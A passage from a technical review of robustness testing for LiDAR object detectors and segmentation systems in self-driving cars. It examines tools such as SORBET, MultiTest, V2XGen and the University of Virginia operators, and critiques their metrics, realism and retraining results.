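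An obstacle can also stop counting as detected while the detector still reports it in nearly the same place. In the earlier example, a car counted as missed once its box was about 30 cm off to the side. If the box is already 25 cm off and the edit moves it another 6 cm, the car counts as missed, but the box has not moved far enough to be counted among those displaced by more than 0.1 m. PointPillars must have had many such cases, because uniform noise over the whole scan changed its number of detections by 1,278 but moved only 409 of its boxes by more than 0.1 m. Pham and colleagues found that the typical IoU on unedited scans was only 0.7 to 0.8, so many car boxes started close to the threshold.

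The results don't separate boxes that moved from boxes that vanished, although a 6 cm shift matters much less for a car on the road than a vanished box. The displaced boxes are easier to interpret, and some moved far. The largest displacement for PointPillars was 2.3 m, enough to put a detected car in the wrong lane and change the path that the driving system predicts for it.

Pham and colleagues also report that detectors amplify a 2 cm shift by a median factor of five to eight. In the 2024 version, they say that this median covers only deviations of more than 0.1 m. Because 0.1 m is five times 2 cm, the median had to be at least five. Most boxes moved by less than 0.1 m under the 2 cm edits, and the factor does not apply to them.

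### Zeros and a restless baseline

Uniform noise on the obstacles changed no detections and displaced no boxes for PointPillars, Voxel R-CNN and TED. Gaussian noise with the same 2 cm limit changed 391, 533 and 255 detections, respectively. For TED, uniform noise across the whole scan also changed no detections and displaced no boxes, while Gaussian noise changed 394 detections.

Pham and colleagues attribute the zeros on obstacles to the loose fit of the original boxes and the influence of points outside them. Both would weaken the effect of Gaussian noise just as much. Real noise on thousands of obstacles should also push at least a few borderline boxes over the threshold. One would expect zeros if the detector received an unchanged scan, or one with hardly any points moved. PointRCNN's figures fit this too, since its detections changed by only 20 under the same edit. That is not far above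 the variation between identical runs, where its total differs by four to seven.

An error in generating or saving the uniform noise would produce this pattern, but the published figures aren't enough to confirm it. In the 2024 version of the paper, the distributions determine which points move, but in the 2025 version they determine the shifts themselves. Until someone reruns this condition, the zeros are poor evidence of robustness. The 17.5% also comes from uniform noise, so the Gaussian figure of 13.9% for the same detector is safer to quote.

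Apollo has the reverse problem, in that most of the effect is present when the scan has hardly changed. Removing one or two points from the obstacles displaced 12.5% of its boxes, and none of the 2 cm errors displaced more than 16.0%. Pham and colleagues attribute this to the way Apollo filters obstacles, using a confidence score combined over all the points in a region, which a single missing point can push below the threshold.

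Another possibility is that Apollo's boxes differ from run to run on the same scan. Pham and colleagues ran each detector five times per input to allow for unstable output. The 2024 version reports medians only for PointRCNN and Apollo, and gives the size of the variation only for PointRCNN. Taking the median doesn't remove the variation, because if about 1,500 of Apollo's boxes moved between any two runs, each of the five would show about 1,500 displaced boxes. The claim that removing two points harms detection depends almost entirely on Apollo's results, since the same edit changed PointRCNN's detections by 17 and had no effect on the other three detectors. A repeat run on unedited scans, which Zhou and Sun's tests also lacked, would show how much of the 12.5% is due to the edit.

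### How realistic the edits are

KITTI's scans already contain errors of up to 2 cm, the scanner's stated limit, so the 2 cm that SORBET adds can put a point 4 cm off. If the two errors are independent and equally large, the typical error grows by about 41%. The edited scans are therefore noisier than any that KITTI's scanner would record if it met its specification.

This matters less for stability than for accuracy. Two scans of a motionless street taken a tenth of a second apart each contain their own noise, so the typical difference between them is also √2 times the error of one scan. A seed scan and its edited copy differ less than that, because they share the original noise and differ only by the added part. SORBET can't show how many detections are already lost to the sensor's own noise, because no noise-free version of the scans exists.

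The direction of the shifts is less realistic. A LiDAR measures distance along its beam, so a timing error moves a point towards or away from the sensor. SORBET moves points in any direction because the data sheets give only the size of the error. Moving a whole obstacle 2 cm sideways imitates an error in the beam's angle, which a different specification covers.

The edits for colour and material have the largest effects but the least evidence behind them. The 60% and 67% figures come from a 2021 experiment by Sequeira and colleagues on how colour affects LiDAR. In the 2024 version, Pham and colleagues wrote that they could not find the actual number of points for each colour and material, and called their figures assumptions. The 2025 version describes the percentages as "informed by empirical data". SORBET also applies the percentages to every obstacle in the scan, whatever its colour,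 so a car that was already black loses 60% of the few points it had.

The edit is even harsher on distant obstacles. By the earlier estimate, the rear of a car 50 m away receives at most 80 points, and the edit leaves 32. Obstacles that had only a handful of points may no longer be fair tests. The added points are also a problem, because a scanner sends out a fixed pattern of pulses and can gain a point only where an earlier pulse failed to return, whereas SORBET puts the copies wherever points already exist.

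Pham and colleagues argue that their edits are more realistic than those of earlier benchmarks. They compared their noise with one benchmark's Gaussian noise in a statistical test and found a highly significant difference (z = −62). But with more than 100,000 points in a scan, such a test detects even trivial differences, and it doesn't show which kind of noise is closer to a real sensor's.

### Retraining on edited scans

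Pham and colleagues also retrained PointPillars, PointRCNN and Voxel R-CNN on edited scans. They kept the training set at its original size and replaced two thirds of it with edited versions. They tried three edits: adding Gaussian noise to the whole scan, adding Gaussian noise to obstacles, and removing 60% of the obstacles' points.

Detectors retrained on noisy scans found only 0.3% to 1.2% more obstacles on such scans, and their results on the original scans changed by 0.1% to 0.2%. Detectors retrained on scans with thinned obstacles found 6.5% to 10.8% more obstacles on thinned scans, but 4.4% to 5.1% fewer on the original scans. Pham and colleagues suggest that these detectors had seen too few obstacles with their normal number of points, since the edited scans had replaced originals instead of adding to them.

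SORBET also reports that retraining reduced the change in detections under noise by 0.8% to 10.6%. These must be relative reductions. Gaussian noise over the whole scan had changed only 6.1% of PointPillars' detections before retraining, so the 6.7% reduction reported for that case cannot be in percentage points. The change therefore fell from 6.1% to about 5.7%, a modest improvement given that the detector was retrained on the same noise used to test it.

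### Heavier damage in corruption benchmarks

Computer-vision researchers usually test robustness with stronger edits. *Common Corruption Robustness of Point Cloud Detectors* (2022) was an early benchmark of this kind for LiDAR. The most extensive, *Benchmarking Robustness of 3D Object Detection to Common Corruptions in Autonomous Driving* (Dong, Kang and colleagues, 2023), defines 27 corruptions of LiDAR and camera data, each at five levels of severity. They include snow, rain, fog, lost points, noise, fast-moving objects and misaligned sensors. The paper applies them to three public datasets to create the benchmarks KITTI-C, nuScenes-C and Waymo-C.

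The Gaussian noise in KITTI-C has a standard deviation of 2 cm at the mildest level and 10 cm at the strongest. It is added to each of the three axes separately, so even the mildest level moves points about 3.2 cm on average, well beyond SORBET's limit. The two kinds of test therefore hardly overlap in the size of the errors they introduce.

They also score the detectors differently. SORBET compares a detector's boxes before and after an edit. Dong and colleagues calculate average precision on the corrupted scans, average it over all corruptions and severities to obtain AP_cor, and compare it with the score on clean scans:

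relative corruption error = (AP_clean − AP_cor) / AP_clean.

This single number makes detectors easy to rank, but it can hide large differences between them. For cars that KITTI grades as hard, PointPillars falls from 75.2 on clean scans to an average of 61.9, and PointRCNN from 78.1 to 64.3. The relative error is about 18% for both. Under Gaussian noise alone, PointPillars drops only to 71.1, while PointRCNN drops to 56.7. In simulated snow, PointPillars does worse, scoring 33.0 to PointRCNN's 45.4.

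The Gaussian result is important support for SORBET's ranking of the two detectors, because a different team using different noise and a different measure also found PointRCNN much more sensitive to shifted points than PointPillars. This makes the ranking more trustworthy than any of SORBET's individual percentages. The snow result limits how far the ranking can be generalized, because a detector that tolerates small range errors may still do badly when snowflakes add and block points.

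Dong and colleagues found that robustness to corruption was strongly correlated with accuracy on clean data. SORBET's results partly agree. Of the four detectors with known benchmark scores, TED and Voxel R-CNN scored highest and changed least under 2 cm noise over the whole scan, but PointRCNN does not fit the pattern.

Dong and colleagues checked whether simulated weather resembles real weather using nuScenes, which includes scans recorded in rain. CenterPoint, a detector that locates obstacles by their centres, scored 56.1 in simulated rain and 54.2 in real rain. The two sets of scans come from different streets, so the comparison is only approximate. A similar check would be valuable for SORBET's colour edits, and a tester could do it by scanning a white car and a black car of the same model from the same place.

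### Retraining against severe corruption

Dong and colleagues tried several standard forms of data augmentation and found little gain in robustness. Han, Shen and colleagues (2026) had more success in *Provisioning Robust and Efficient LiDAR Perception for Autonomous Driving* by training on the corruptions themselves. They used six corruptions at the second-highest severity: rain, snow, Gaussian noise, scattered background points, and fewer or more points overall. The corruptions reduced PointRCNN's score for moderately difficult cars from 80.7 to 61.0, and that of SECOND, a voxel-based detector, from 81.6 to 62.2.

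Han and colleagues then retrained both detectors on equal numbers of clean and corrupted scans. Unlike Pham and colleagues, they kept all the clean scans. PointRCNN's score rose to 64.7 on corrupted scans and fell by 0.6 points on clean ones. SECOND's score rose more on corrupted scans, to 67.8, but fell by 3.6 points on clean ones.

The order of the training scans also mattered. Han and colleagues ran seven detectors on each clean scan and its corrupted copy, and measured how far the confidence and position of the boxes changed and how many boxes had no counterpart. This is close to a metamorphic test, with the size of the violation used to measure difficulty. When they trained PointRCNN on the least affected scans first, it scored 82.1 on clean scans and 67.1 on corrupted ones, compared with 79.6 and 64.9 when it was trained in random order. The loss on clean data that Pham and colleagues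 saw may therefore not be inevitable, although even the best version scored 15 points lower on corrupted scans than on clean ones.

Retraining can't restore missing points. On ONCE, another driving dataset, it raised PointRCNN's score for cars on corrupted scans from 49.6 to 64.6 within 30 m of the sensor, but only from 7.6 to 7.7 beyond 50 m, where cars have few points to begin with.

### Newer detectors

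The four academic detectors in SORBET date from 2019 to 2023. Most evidence on later designs comes from other kinds of disturbance. *Towards robust multimodal 3D object detection via visual foundation models* (2026) still uses the 27 corruptions to compare recent systems that combine cameras and LiDAR. *Toward Robust LiDAR Semantic Segmentation for Real-World Deployment* (2026), which is about labelling individual points, uses the eight corruptions in another benchmark, Robo3D, including fog, wet ground and missing beams.

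Small sensor errors have received less attention. *Robust 3D Object Detection using Probabilistic Point Clouds from Single-Photon LiDARs* (2025) notes that little earlier work had tested 3D perception under physically accurate sensor noise, and finds that widely used detectors perform worse under it.

*Comprehensive Robustness Analysis of LiDAR-based 3D Object Detection in Autonomous Driving* makes the most direct comparison of old and new designs, using adversarial attacks to compare two recent detectors, PillarNeSt and FocalFormer3D, with PointPillars and CenterPoint. The recent detectors are far more accurate on clean nuScenes scans, where PillarNeSt scores 66.9 to PointPillars' 35.9 and FocalFormer3D scores 70.5 to CenterPoint's 58.0, but they were as vulnerable to the attacks as the older ones. Large voxel-based detectors were more vulnerable than pillar-based ones to coordinated shifts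 of the points.

The effect of an edit depends heavily on how the attacker chooses it. An attack that used CenterPoint's internal calculations to find the most harmful shifts cut the detector's score for cars on nuScenes by 65.5%. Another attack, which had no access to those calculations, left the score practically unchanged. The 65.5% drop shows that a higher benchmark score does not guarantee resistance to shifted points, but as with any adversarial attack, it does not indicate failure rates in traffic. Running the same SORBET edits on PillarNeSt and FocalFormer3D could answer the separate question of how they would respond to random errors of 2 cm.

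## Inserting simulated cars: MultiTest

SORBET's edits disturb obstacles already in the scan. Inserting a car gives the detector another obstacle to find and may hide part of the existing ones. Gao and colleagues presented MultiTest, a testing tool that inserts 3D computer models of cars into scenes from KITTI, at a software-engineering conference in Lisbon in April 2024. They built it for systems that combine LiDAR with a camera, so it edits the scan and the matching photograph together. They also used it to test SECOND, the voxel-based detector, on scans alone.

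SECOND's average precision fell by 26 points on the tests that MultiTest's search selected. How much of that loss would occur on the road depends on how closely the inserted cars resemble real ones and how the search chose their positions.

### Why a recorded car can't simply be pasted in

Developers who train detectors often copy the points of an annotated obstacle from one scan into another. Fang, Zuo and colleagues note in *LiDAR-Aug* that this can produce scenes with people inside bushes, cars passing through walls and cyclists inside buildings.

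Even on an empty road, a copied car is realistic only at the position where the scanner recorded it. By the earlier estimate, the rear of a car gets about 2,000 points at 10 m and should get about 220 at 30 m, so a copy moved from 10 m to 30 m has about nine times as many points as it should. The recording also contains only the sides of the car that faced the sensor. If a tester moves the copy to the next lane, it lacks the points that the laser would record on the side of a real car there.

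The tester could avoid both problems by pasting the car at the same distance and angle from the sensor as in the original scan. In a different street, however, a hedge or another car may already occupy that spot. The spot may also be slightly above or below the road, because roads aren't perfectly flat.

The tester also has to delete the recorded points in the inserted car's shadow, the area behind it that the LiDAR can't see. A car 1.8 m wide and 10 m away hides a strip about 3.6 m wide at 20 m and 5.4 m wide at 30 m.

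*TauLiM* (Lin, Liu and colleagues, 2022) is an earlier tool that inserts objects only into LiDAR scans. Its three modules configure the point cloud, filter possible coordinates and insert the object, and it uses a metamorphic relation to judge the detector. Gao and colleagues compared it with MultiTest. In their online supplement, *research question*, they criticise TauLiM for fitting a flat plane to the road, which can put a car in an impossible position, and for producing some points that a real laser could not.

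### How MultiTest builds a scan

MultiTest adds a car in six steps:

1. A neural network called CENet separates the road points from the rest of the scan, according to the tool's *replication package*.
2. The tool picks a car model at random and chooses a position and heading for it on the road.
3. It checks whether the car would collide with anything in the scene, and if so, tries another position.
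4. A virtual LiDAR casts rays at the model and records where they hit.
5. The tool deletes the recorded points that the new car would hide.
6. The graphics program Blender renders the car as the camera would see it, and another neural network adjusts its colours to match the photograph.

The fourth step, ray casting, solves the problems of density and viewing angle together. Each ray starts at the sensor and has a direction given by two angles, one horizontal and one vertical. The software calculates the distance r at which the ray first meets the model's surface, and puts a point there:

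new point = sensor position + r × ray direction.

Gao and colleagues gave the virtual LiDAR the settings of KITTI's scanner, so neighbouring rays are 3.1 cm apart horizontally at 20 m and 6.3 cm at 40 m. The vertical gaps also roughly double, so the rear of a car gets roughly 500 points at 20 m and 125 at 40 m without any correction. Surfaces that face away from the sensor get no points. The tool then randomly removes a small share of the points, to imitate pulses too weak to register, and adds Gaussian noise to the rest.

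The fifth step accounts for objects hidden behind a new car, but not for existing objects, such as a parked van, that hide the new car. *Drivence* (2026), a later tool that extends MultiTest to driving sequences, handles both cases. Its documentation, *data generation*, notes that MultiTest handles only the first. According to the comparison page, *MultiTest v.s. Drivence*, cars inserted by MultiTest remain fully visible in both the photograph and the scan, even where an existing object should cover them.

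This flaw means that some of MultiTest's scans could never come from a real sensor. It does not necessarily inflate the number of failures, because the inserted car has points that the van would have blocked, which may make it easier to detect than a real car in the same place.

### What counts as a failure

Inserting a car should leave the old detections in place and add one more. If s is the seed scan, s′ the mutated scan and b the known box of the inserted car, then

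D(s′) ≈ D(s) ∪ {b}.

Gao and colleagues replace exact equality with a looser criterion derived from average precision, because boxes drift slightly whenever the input changes. In practice, MultiTest loads KITTI's annotations for the seed scan, adds the new car's box and compares the detector's output with that list. It thus uses carried-over ground truth as well as a metamorphic relation, and the errors it counts can include mistakes the detector already made on the seed scan.

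After each insertion, the tool calculates how much of each existing car the new one hides. If more than 90% of a car is hidden, the tool labels it "DontCare", so missing it doesn't count against the detector.

The limit favors the tester, since a car 40 m away with 125 points on its rear can lose 110 of them and still count. The test is realistic because a real car in the inserted car's position would hide just as many points. But the drop in average precision then reflects both avoidable mistakes by the detector and the loss of information about some cars in the scene.

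### Steering the search towards errors

A random insertion often changes nothing of interest, such as when the car stands in plain view on an empty road. MultiTest therefore scores each edited scene by the errors that the detector makes on it, and keeps an insertion only if it raises the score. The score has three parts:

- M adds up (1 − d/d_max) over all missed cars, where d is the car's distance from the sensor and d_max is the LiDAR's maximum range. Near cars count for more, since missing them is more likely to cause a collision.
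- F adds up (1 − d/d_max) × confidence over all false detections, since a confident false box close to the car might trigger emergency braking.
- L is the largest value of 1 − IoU among the boxes that do match a car.

The score is 0.5M + 0.25F + 0.25L.

Suppose the LiDAR's range is 120 m and a seed scan contains two cars, 15 m and 40 m away. The detector finds both, and the worse of its two boxes has an IoU of 0.80. M and F are zero and L is 0.20, so the score is 0.05.

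MultiTest first puts an SUV 30 m away in an empty lane. The detector finds all three cars, and the worst IoU is still 0.80. The score stays at 0.05, so the tool discards the insertion. It then tries the SUV at 25 m. There the SUV hides most of the car at 40 m, and the detector no longer reports that car. M becomes 1 − 40/120, or 0.67, and the score rises to about 0.38. The tool keeps this scene and tries to add another car. If the next insertion causes a false detection 12 m away with a confidence of 0.6, F becomes 0.9 × 0.6, or 0.54. The score rises to about 0.52, and the tool keeps that car too.

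The search can also keep an insertion that causes no error. If the worst IoU falls from 0.80 to 0.79, the score rises by 0.0025, which is enough. This may be why, in a separate experiment by Gao and colleagues with 50 seeds, placing the first car took an average of only 1.3 attempts for SECOND.

Each additional car was harder to place. For SECOND, the search inserted one car in 84% of the seeds, three in 54% and six in 20%. Gao and colleagues found that busy streets make insertion much harder, so scenes with several added cars probably come disproportionately from emptier roads. For the main tests, they allowed up to three cars per scene and five attempts for each.

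### How realistic the scans are

To measure realism, Gao and colleagues used the Fréchet range distance (FRD), which compares a set of edited scans with a set of real ones. A neural network trained to label LiDAR points, RangeNet++, processes both sets. The calculation ignores its labels and uses the internal numbers, or features, that it computes on the way. If the features have the means μ₁ and μ₂ and the covariance matrices Σ₁ and Σ₂ in the two sets, then

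FRD = ‖μ₁ − μ₂‖² + Tr(Σ₁ + Σ₂ − 2(Σ₁Σ₂)^½),

where Tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. With a single feature, the formula reduces to the squared difference of the means plus the squared difference of the standard deviations. Means of 3 and 5 and standard deviations of 2 and 3 give 4 + 1 = 5. Lower values mean greater similarity.

The Fréchet inception distance (FID) does the same for photographs. A third measure, consistency, is the average overlap between the inserted car's box in the photograph and its box from the scan, projected onto the photograph.

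Gao and colleagues edited 200 randomly chosen KITTI scenes. They inserted either recorded or simulated cars, and placed them either at random or by MultiTest's rules. They also combined TauLiM with MetaOD, an older tool that inserts objects into photographs.

| Method | FRD (scans) | FID (photographs) | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pasted cars, random placement | 148.2 | 106.1 | 0.31 |
| Pasted cars, MultiTest's placement | 115.6 | 107.6 | 0.30 |
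| Simulated cars, random placement | 111.1 | 91.3 | 0.83 |
| Simulated cars, MultiTest's placement | 88.9 | 86.9 | 0.82 |
| MetaOD and TauLiM combined | 133.6 | 65.6 | 0.01 |

For scans, simulation and careful placement help by similar amounts, and together they reduce the distance by 40%. MetaOD does better on photographs, but it inserts only one object per image. When MultiTest also inserts only one, its FID is similar, at 62.5. Testers can't combine two single-sensor tools to test a system with both sensors, because the cars end up in different places in the camera and LiDAR data, with a consistency of 0.01.

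The table has no row for a second set of unedited scans, so it does not show what FRD a perfectly realistic edit would achieve. It ranks the methods but doesn't establish that the best of them is good enough. FRD values also can't be compared across datasets. In later work by the same research circle, one tool had an average FRD of 187 on one dataset and 25 on another.

Gao and colleagues also asked 16 people with at least a master's degree in computer science or software engineering to rank the four combinations of car type and placement on 20 scenes. Seven had more than two years' experience with autonomous driving. The results again supported MultiTest's realism. According to *research question*, participants judged mainly by perspective, collisions, hidden objects and position, and less by details such as colour and shape. Their approval is good evidence that the cars were placed sensibly,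 but little evidence that the points on a simulated car form the same fine pattern as those on a real one. People can hardly judge that pattern by eye, but a detector may respond to it.

An experiment by Fang and colleagues suggests that this pattern matters. Their method also inserts rendered 3D models into KITTI scans, but to train detectors rather than test them. They replaced the real cars in the training scans with simulated ones in the same positions. PointRCNN trained on these scans scored 69.4 on moderately difficult real cars, compared with 77.7 after training on real cars. When they moved real cars to simulated positions, the score fell only to 77.2. Placement therefore had little effect, and most of the loss came from the simulated cars themselves.

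MultiTest does the reverse, using simulated cars to test detectors trained on real ones, and it has its own simulator, so the eight-point loss doesn't directly apply to it. But the loss is large enough that some inserted cars may be hard to detect because they are simulated. A tester could check by replacing a real car that the detector finds with a simulated one of the same size and position, then seeing whether the detector still finds it. Other research groups try to avoid the problem by inserting either recordings of real objects or objects generated by a neural network.

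### What the tests found

Gao and colleagues took 3,483 car models from ShapeNet, a public collection of 3D models, and removed damaged files and unusual vehicles such as racing cars, which left 1,674. They generated tests from 200 KITTI seeds for each of five perception systems, with and without the guided search, and repeated the experiment five times.

Three of the systems combine LiDAR and camera data. CLOCs merges the boxes from two separate detectors, EPNet combines features from both sensors inside one network, and FConv uses boxes found in the photograph to select which part of the scan to examine. SECOND uses only LiDAR, and Cascade R-CNN uses only the camera. On unedited data, the four systems that output 3D boxes scored between 89.1 and 90.4 for cars of moderate difficulty.

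These scores are higher than usual. The MultiTest paper reports 89.1 for SECOND, while Fang and colleagues measured 76.5 under KITTI's rule of 70% overlap. The difference is probably due to MultiTest's looser limit of 50%. The looser limit makes the failures more serious, because a box must be well off its car to count as wrong.

The table gives the results for 3D detection, with random insertion before the slash and guided insertion after it. A misplaced box is one that touches its car but overlaps it too little.

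| System | Loss of AP (points) | Missed cars | False detections | Misplaced boxes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SECOND (LiDAR only) | 9.2 / 26.0 | 34 / 51 | 67 / 71 | 23 / 21 |
| EPNet | 0.5 / 10.3 | 31 / 49 | 10 / 9 | 9 / 11 |
| CLOCs | 5.8 / 22.6 | 90 / 153 | 38 / 39 | 25 / 24 |
| FConv | 20.3 / 32.3 | 135 / 178 | 65 / 81 | 83 / 86 |

Four systems with nearly equal benchmark scores lost between 0.5 and 20.3 points from random insertions. The benchmark scores did not predict which system would lose the least, as was also the case for PointPillars and PointRCNN under small sensor errors.

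Adding a camera didn't always help. SECOND, which uses only LiDAR, missed fewer cars than CLOCs and FConv, which also use a camera. The counts for random insertion give a fairer comparison, since the guided search chose different scenes for each system. FConv may have missed so many cars because it never examines a part of the scan where the camera has found nothing.

Guidance mainly helped find more missed cars, an error that accounts for half of the score's weighting. Across the four systems, the average number of missed cars rose from 72 to 108, while false detections rose only from 45 to 50 and misplaced boxes hardly changed.

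TauLiM's insertions lowered SECOND's average precision by only 5.8 points, yet the detector made 56 false detections on them, not far below the 67 on MultiTest's random insertions and the 71 on its guided ones. If the inserted cars had caused most of these, the number should have varied more between the tools, so many of the false boxes were probably there before the edit. EPNet's results also suggest that many errors predate the edits, since it missed 31 cars in the random tests but lost only half a point of average precision. The counts are best read as errors on edited scenes, whether or not the edits caused them.

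From random to guided insertion, SECOND's total errors rose by about 15%, from 124 to 143, but its loss of average precision almost tripled, from 9.2 to 26 points. Two features of the design could contribute to this difference. First, the published algorithm outputs a scene only if at least one insertion raised the score. This excludes the seeds on which SECOND performed well after every insertion, which lowers the average over the rest. Second, Gao and colleagues counted errors only where the system's confidence exceeded 0.5, whereas average precision usually includes less confident detections as well. The 26-point loss therefore describes a selected set of scenes, and the 9.2 points from random insertion are a better estimate of how an added car affects SECOND.

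### Finding failures without measuring their frequency

A search that keeps the worst of several attempts can make rare failures look common. Suppose a detector fails on 10% of random insertions, and the attempts are independent. With five attempts, the chance of finding at least one failure is 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41%. With 15 attempts, enough for three cars with five tries each, it is 79%. A tester could then present scenes in which the detector fails about four times out of five, even though it still fails on only 10% of random insertions.

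This helps a developer who wants to repair the detector, because the search finds failing scenes with less computation and each one is a concrete example to examine. If the inserted car is realistic, a single failing scene also disproves the claim that the detector always copes with such situations. To estimate risk on the road, the tester would instead have to draw the types, positions and headings of the new cars from recorded traffic, and count every result.

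MultiTest's random mode comes closer to this but still falls short, because it adds cars wherever they fit on the road, regardless of how often drivers are there. A scene with three extra cars may also be much more crowded than the original.

### Retraining on the generated scenes

Gao and colleagues generated 1,000 test scenes for each system, added 200 of them to the KITTI training data, and retrained the system. On the remaining 800 scenes, the mean score across all systems and both 2D and 3D detection rose from 69.1 to 86.2. SECOND improved less, from 65.8 to 76.4, and stayed well below the 89.1 it scored on unedited data.

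SECOND achieved most of its gain without the guided search. Retraining on random insertions raised its score to 74.9, only 1.5 points below its score after retraining on guided insertions. Even TauLiM's scenes raised it to 71.0, which suggests that part of the benefit comes from seeing more inserted cars of any kind.

The training and test scenes were made with the same simulator and the same collection of car models. A detector can improve its scores on the test scenes by learning to handle crowded streets and partly hidden cars, which would help on the road, or by getting used to the way ray casting reproduces ShapeNet models, which would not. Scores on generated scenes can't show which of these happened. Testing the retrained SECOND on unedited KITTI scans would at least have shown whether retraining made it worse on those scans, as it did when Pham and colleagues retrained detectors on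 thinned obstacles.

Even if training on the generated scenes improved a detector's results on real scans, that would not prove the scenes were realistic. In the tests by Fang and colleagues, ordinary copy-and-paste raised PointPillars' score for real cars from 73.6 to 77.0, even though it put some cars inside walls and left out shadows. Rendered cars raised the score slightly more, to 77.8. Crude scenes can help training if they add variety, but a test needs realistic scenes because an artefact can cause a false verdict.

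### Cars that share their sensor data

MultiTest edits the view from one car. *Generating Realistic Test Scenes for V2X Communication Systems* (Guo, Gao and colleagues, 2026) extends the method to cars that exchange sensor data by radio, so that one car can detect a pedestrian or vehicle hidden from another. The tool is called V2XGen, and V2X stands for "vehicle-to-everything".

V2XGen inserts cars into scans from several vehicles that share data, so an inserted car has to look right from each vehicle's position. It converts the car's position into each vehicle's coordinates, casts rays from each vehicle's virtual LiDAR, and removes hidden points separately in each scan. Unlike MultiTest, it also removes the parts of the new car that existing objects would cover. At least one vehicle's view of the car must be less than 90% blocked.

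V2XGen can also delete a car. It removes the points inside the annotated box, reconstructs the road surface the car had hidden, and uses 3D models to complete any vehicles behind it. It combines deletion and insertion to move a car, turn it by 5 to 30 degrees or change its dimensions by up to 10%.

V2XGen also guards against simulated cars that may be unrecognisable. After it inserts or moves a car, at least one detector working with a single vehicle's scan must find that car. Otherwise, V2XGen discards the scene and tries again. The remaining failures are then more likely to come from the way a system combines the scans. However, the tests leave out cars that every single-vehicle detector misses, which would be the most dangerous ones if they were realistic.

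Guo and colleagues compared how realistic V2XGen's scans were with scans from a combination of older methods, which used MultiTest for insertions. After one edit per scene, V2XGen's average FRD was 187 on the V2V4Real dataset, compared with 200 for the older methods, and 25 on V2X-Real, compared with 53. The edits were a random mixture of all five kinds, so the difference can't be attributed to insertion alone.

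They also checked whether realism and detection scores were related. All six systems they tested had lower average precision on less realistic scans (those with a higher FRD). Guo and colleagues conclude that they have no evidence that unrealistic edits systematically harm detection. But we would expect this correlation if artefacts caused some of the errors. It could also arise because scenes with three edits are both less realistic and harder than scenes with one. Comparing scenes with equal numbers of edits would be more informative.

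The experiments with guidance show how strongly the selection of scenes affects the error rate. V2XGen gives high scores to scenes where the system misses cars that are far from the main vehicle or hidden from it, even though another vehicle has a good view of them. Guo and colleagues generated one large pool of scenes from V2V4Real and kept 15% of it, choosing either at random or by score. For cars at least partly hidden from the main vehicle, the same six systems had error rates of 16% to 27% with random selection and 31% to 45% with selection by score.

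In the V2XGen experiments, which applied each kind of edit once to every seed, insertion reduced average precision the least and rotation the most. The large losses in the MultiTest experiments may therefore come more from the search and from placing several cars in one scene than from insertion itself. The comparison is loose because the V2XGen systems can also use additional viewpoints.

Guo and colleagues tested their retrained systems on unedited scenes, and all six improved on both datasets, by 5 to 19 points. The way they divided the data weakens this result. They randomly split the original test set in half, generated training scenes from the first half and ran the final test on the second. V2V4Real's test set consists of nine recorded drives. If they split it by individual scan, many test scans were nearly identical to scans in the training half, and the systems could have improved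 simply by learning those streets. For the system that merges finished boxes, randomly selected training scenes raised the score from 55.2 to 68.1, almost as much as guided selection, which raised it to 68.4. Retraining on the first half without edits would show how much the inserted, deleted and moved cars contributed.

Both tools edit each moment separately, so neither can test whether a system keeps track of an inserted car as it moves. *Drivence* adds several vehicles to whole sequences of scans and photographs, moves them according to six common driving patterns, and tests five tracking systems on the edited sequences.

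## Adding, removing and reshaping vehicles: the University of Virginia tests

In *Generating Realistic and Diverse Tests for LiDAR-Based Perception Systems*, Christian, Woodlief and Elbaum (2023) went beyond inserting cars. Their operators add, remove, deform and rescale vehicles, change how strongly vehicles reflect light, as different paint would, and replace road signs. They generated over 50,000 edited scans for five perception systems and found errors that could have had real consequences on the road.

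The five systems perform semantic segmentation, which means they give every point in a scan a label such as "car", "road" or "building" instead of drawing boxes around objects.

### Labels instead of boxes

A segmentation system learns from scans in which people have labelled every point. *SemanticKITTI* (Behley, Garbade and colleagues, 2019) provides such labels for all the driving sequences in KITTI's odometry benchmark, covering the scanner's full 360-degree view.

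The usual score is again IoU, but measured in points instead of volume. If a car has 200 points and the system labels 150 of them "car", along with 50 points of the hedge next to it, the IoU is 150 / (200 + 50), or 0.6. Benchmarks normally pool the points of a class over all scans before calculating IoU, so by the earlier estimate, the rear of one car at 10 m counts as much as the rears of 25 cars at 50 m.

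The system labels points instead of drawing boxes, so a detected car can no longer count as missed because its box is 35 cm off to the side. But the labels on a car can be partly right. If the system labels 60% of the car's points "car" and the rest "vegetation", a later step has to group the points into an obstacle, and whether the self-driving car brakes also depends on that step. Labels also don't separate two cars parked bumper to bumper. A failure in these tests is therefore a region of wrong labels, and can't be compared with the counts of missed cars in the MultiTest or SORBET experiments.

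### The method's origin in camera images

The method grew out of work on photographs. *Semantic Image Fuzzing of AI Perception Systems* (Woodlief, Elbaum and Sullivan, 2022) tested five systems that label every pixel in an image. Cameras still get most of the attention in this field. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (2026), a survey of how tests differ from real driving, counts 40 studies of camera perception and 17 of LiDAR perception.

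The central idea is that an edit must change the sensor data and the human labels together. Let s be a recording, L its labels, and P(s) the labels that the system computes. An operator T has one part that edits the recording and another that edits the labels, and the system passes if

P(T(s)) ≈ T(L).

This relation resembles the one for the moved car in the first section, except that the right-hand side starts from human labels instead of the system's earlier output. The tester therefore needs an annotated recording, but a system can't pass by making the same mistake on both the original and edited scans.

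Woodlief and colleagues also define realism in a way that a tester can apply. A sensor reading "conforms" if some possible arrangement of the real world could have produced it. A failure on a reading that doesn't conform is probably a false positive, by which they mean a failure that would not occur in the real world. (This has nothing to do with a detector's false detections.)

To keep edits realistic, the University of Virginia researchers design each one on the labels before applying it to the pixels. They use the labels to check that the image contains what the edit requires, such as a road for adding a car or an existing car for repainting. They take the material for the edit from other recordings in the same dataset, whereas Gao and colleagues rendered their cars by ray casting.

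### Adding a vehicle

In the 2022 version, the software adds a car to a photograph as follows:

1. It picks a base image that contains a road.
2. It picks a car from another image. Nothing may hide any part of the car, and the longer side of its outline must measure at least 100 pixels (50 for a pedestrian).
3. It checks that the two images have their vanishing points in the same quadrant, so that the perspective roughly agrees.
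4. It checks that the lower left corner of the car's outline would be on the road.
5. It checks that the median brightness of the car is within about 2% of that of the area it would cover.
6. If a check fails, it tries another car. Otherwise it copies the car to the same pixel position as in its original image, and writes "car" into the labels there.

These checks missed some impossible images. One car was much too small for its surroundings, and another was placed on top of a person walking a dog. The software doesn't add a shadow under a new car, because that would require the position of the sun and a 3D model of the scene.

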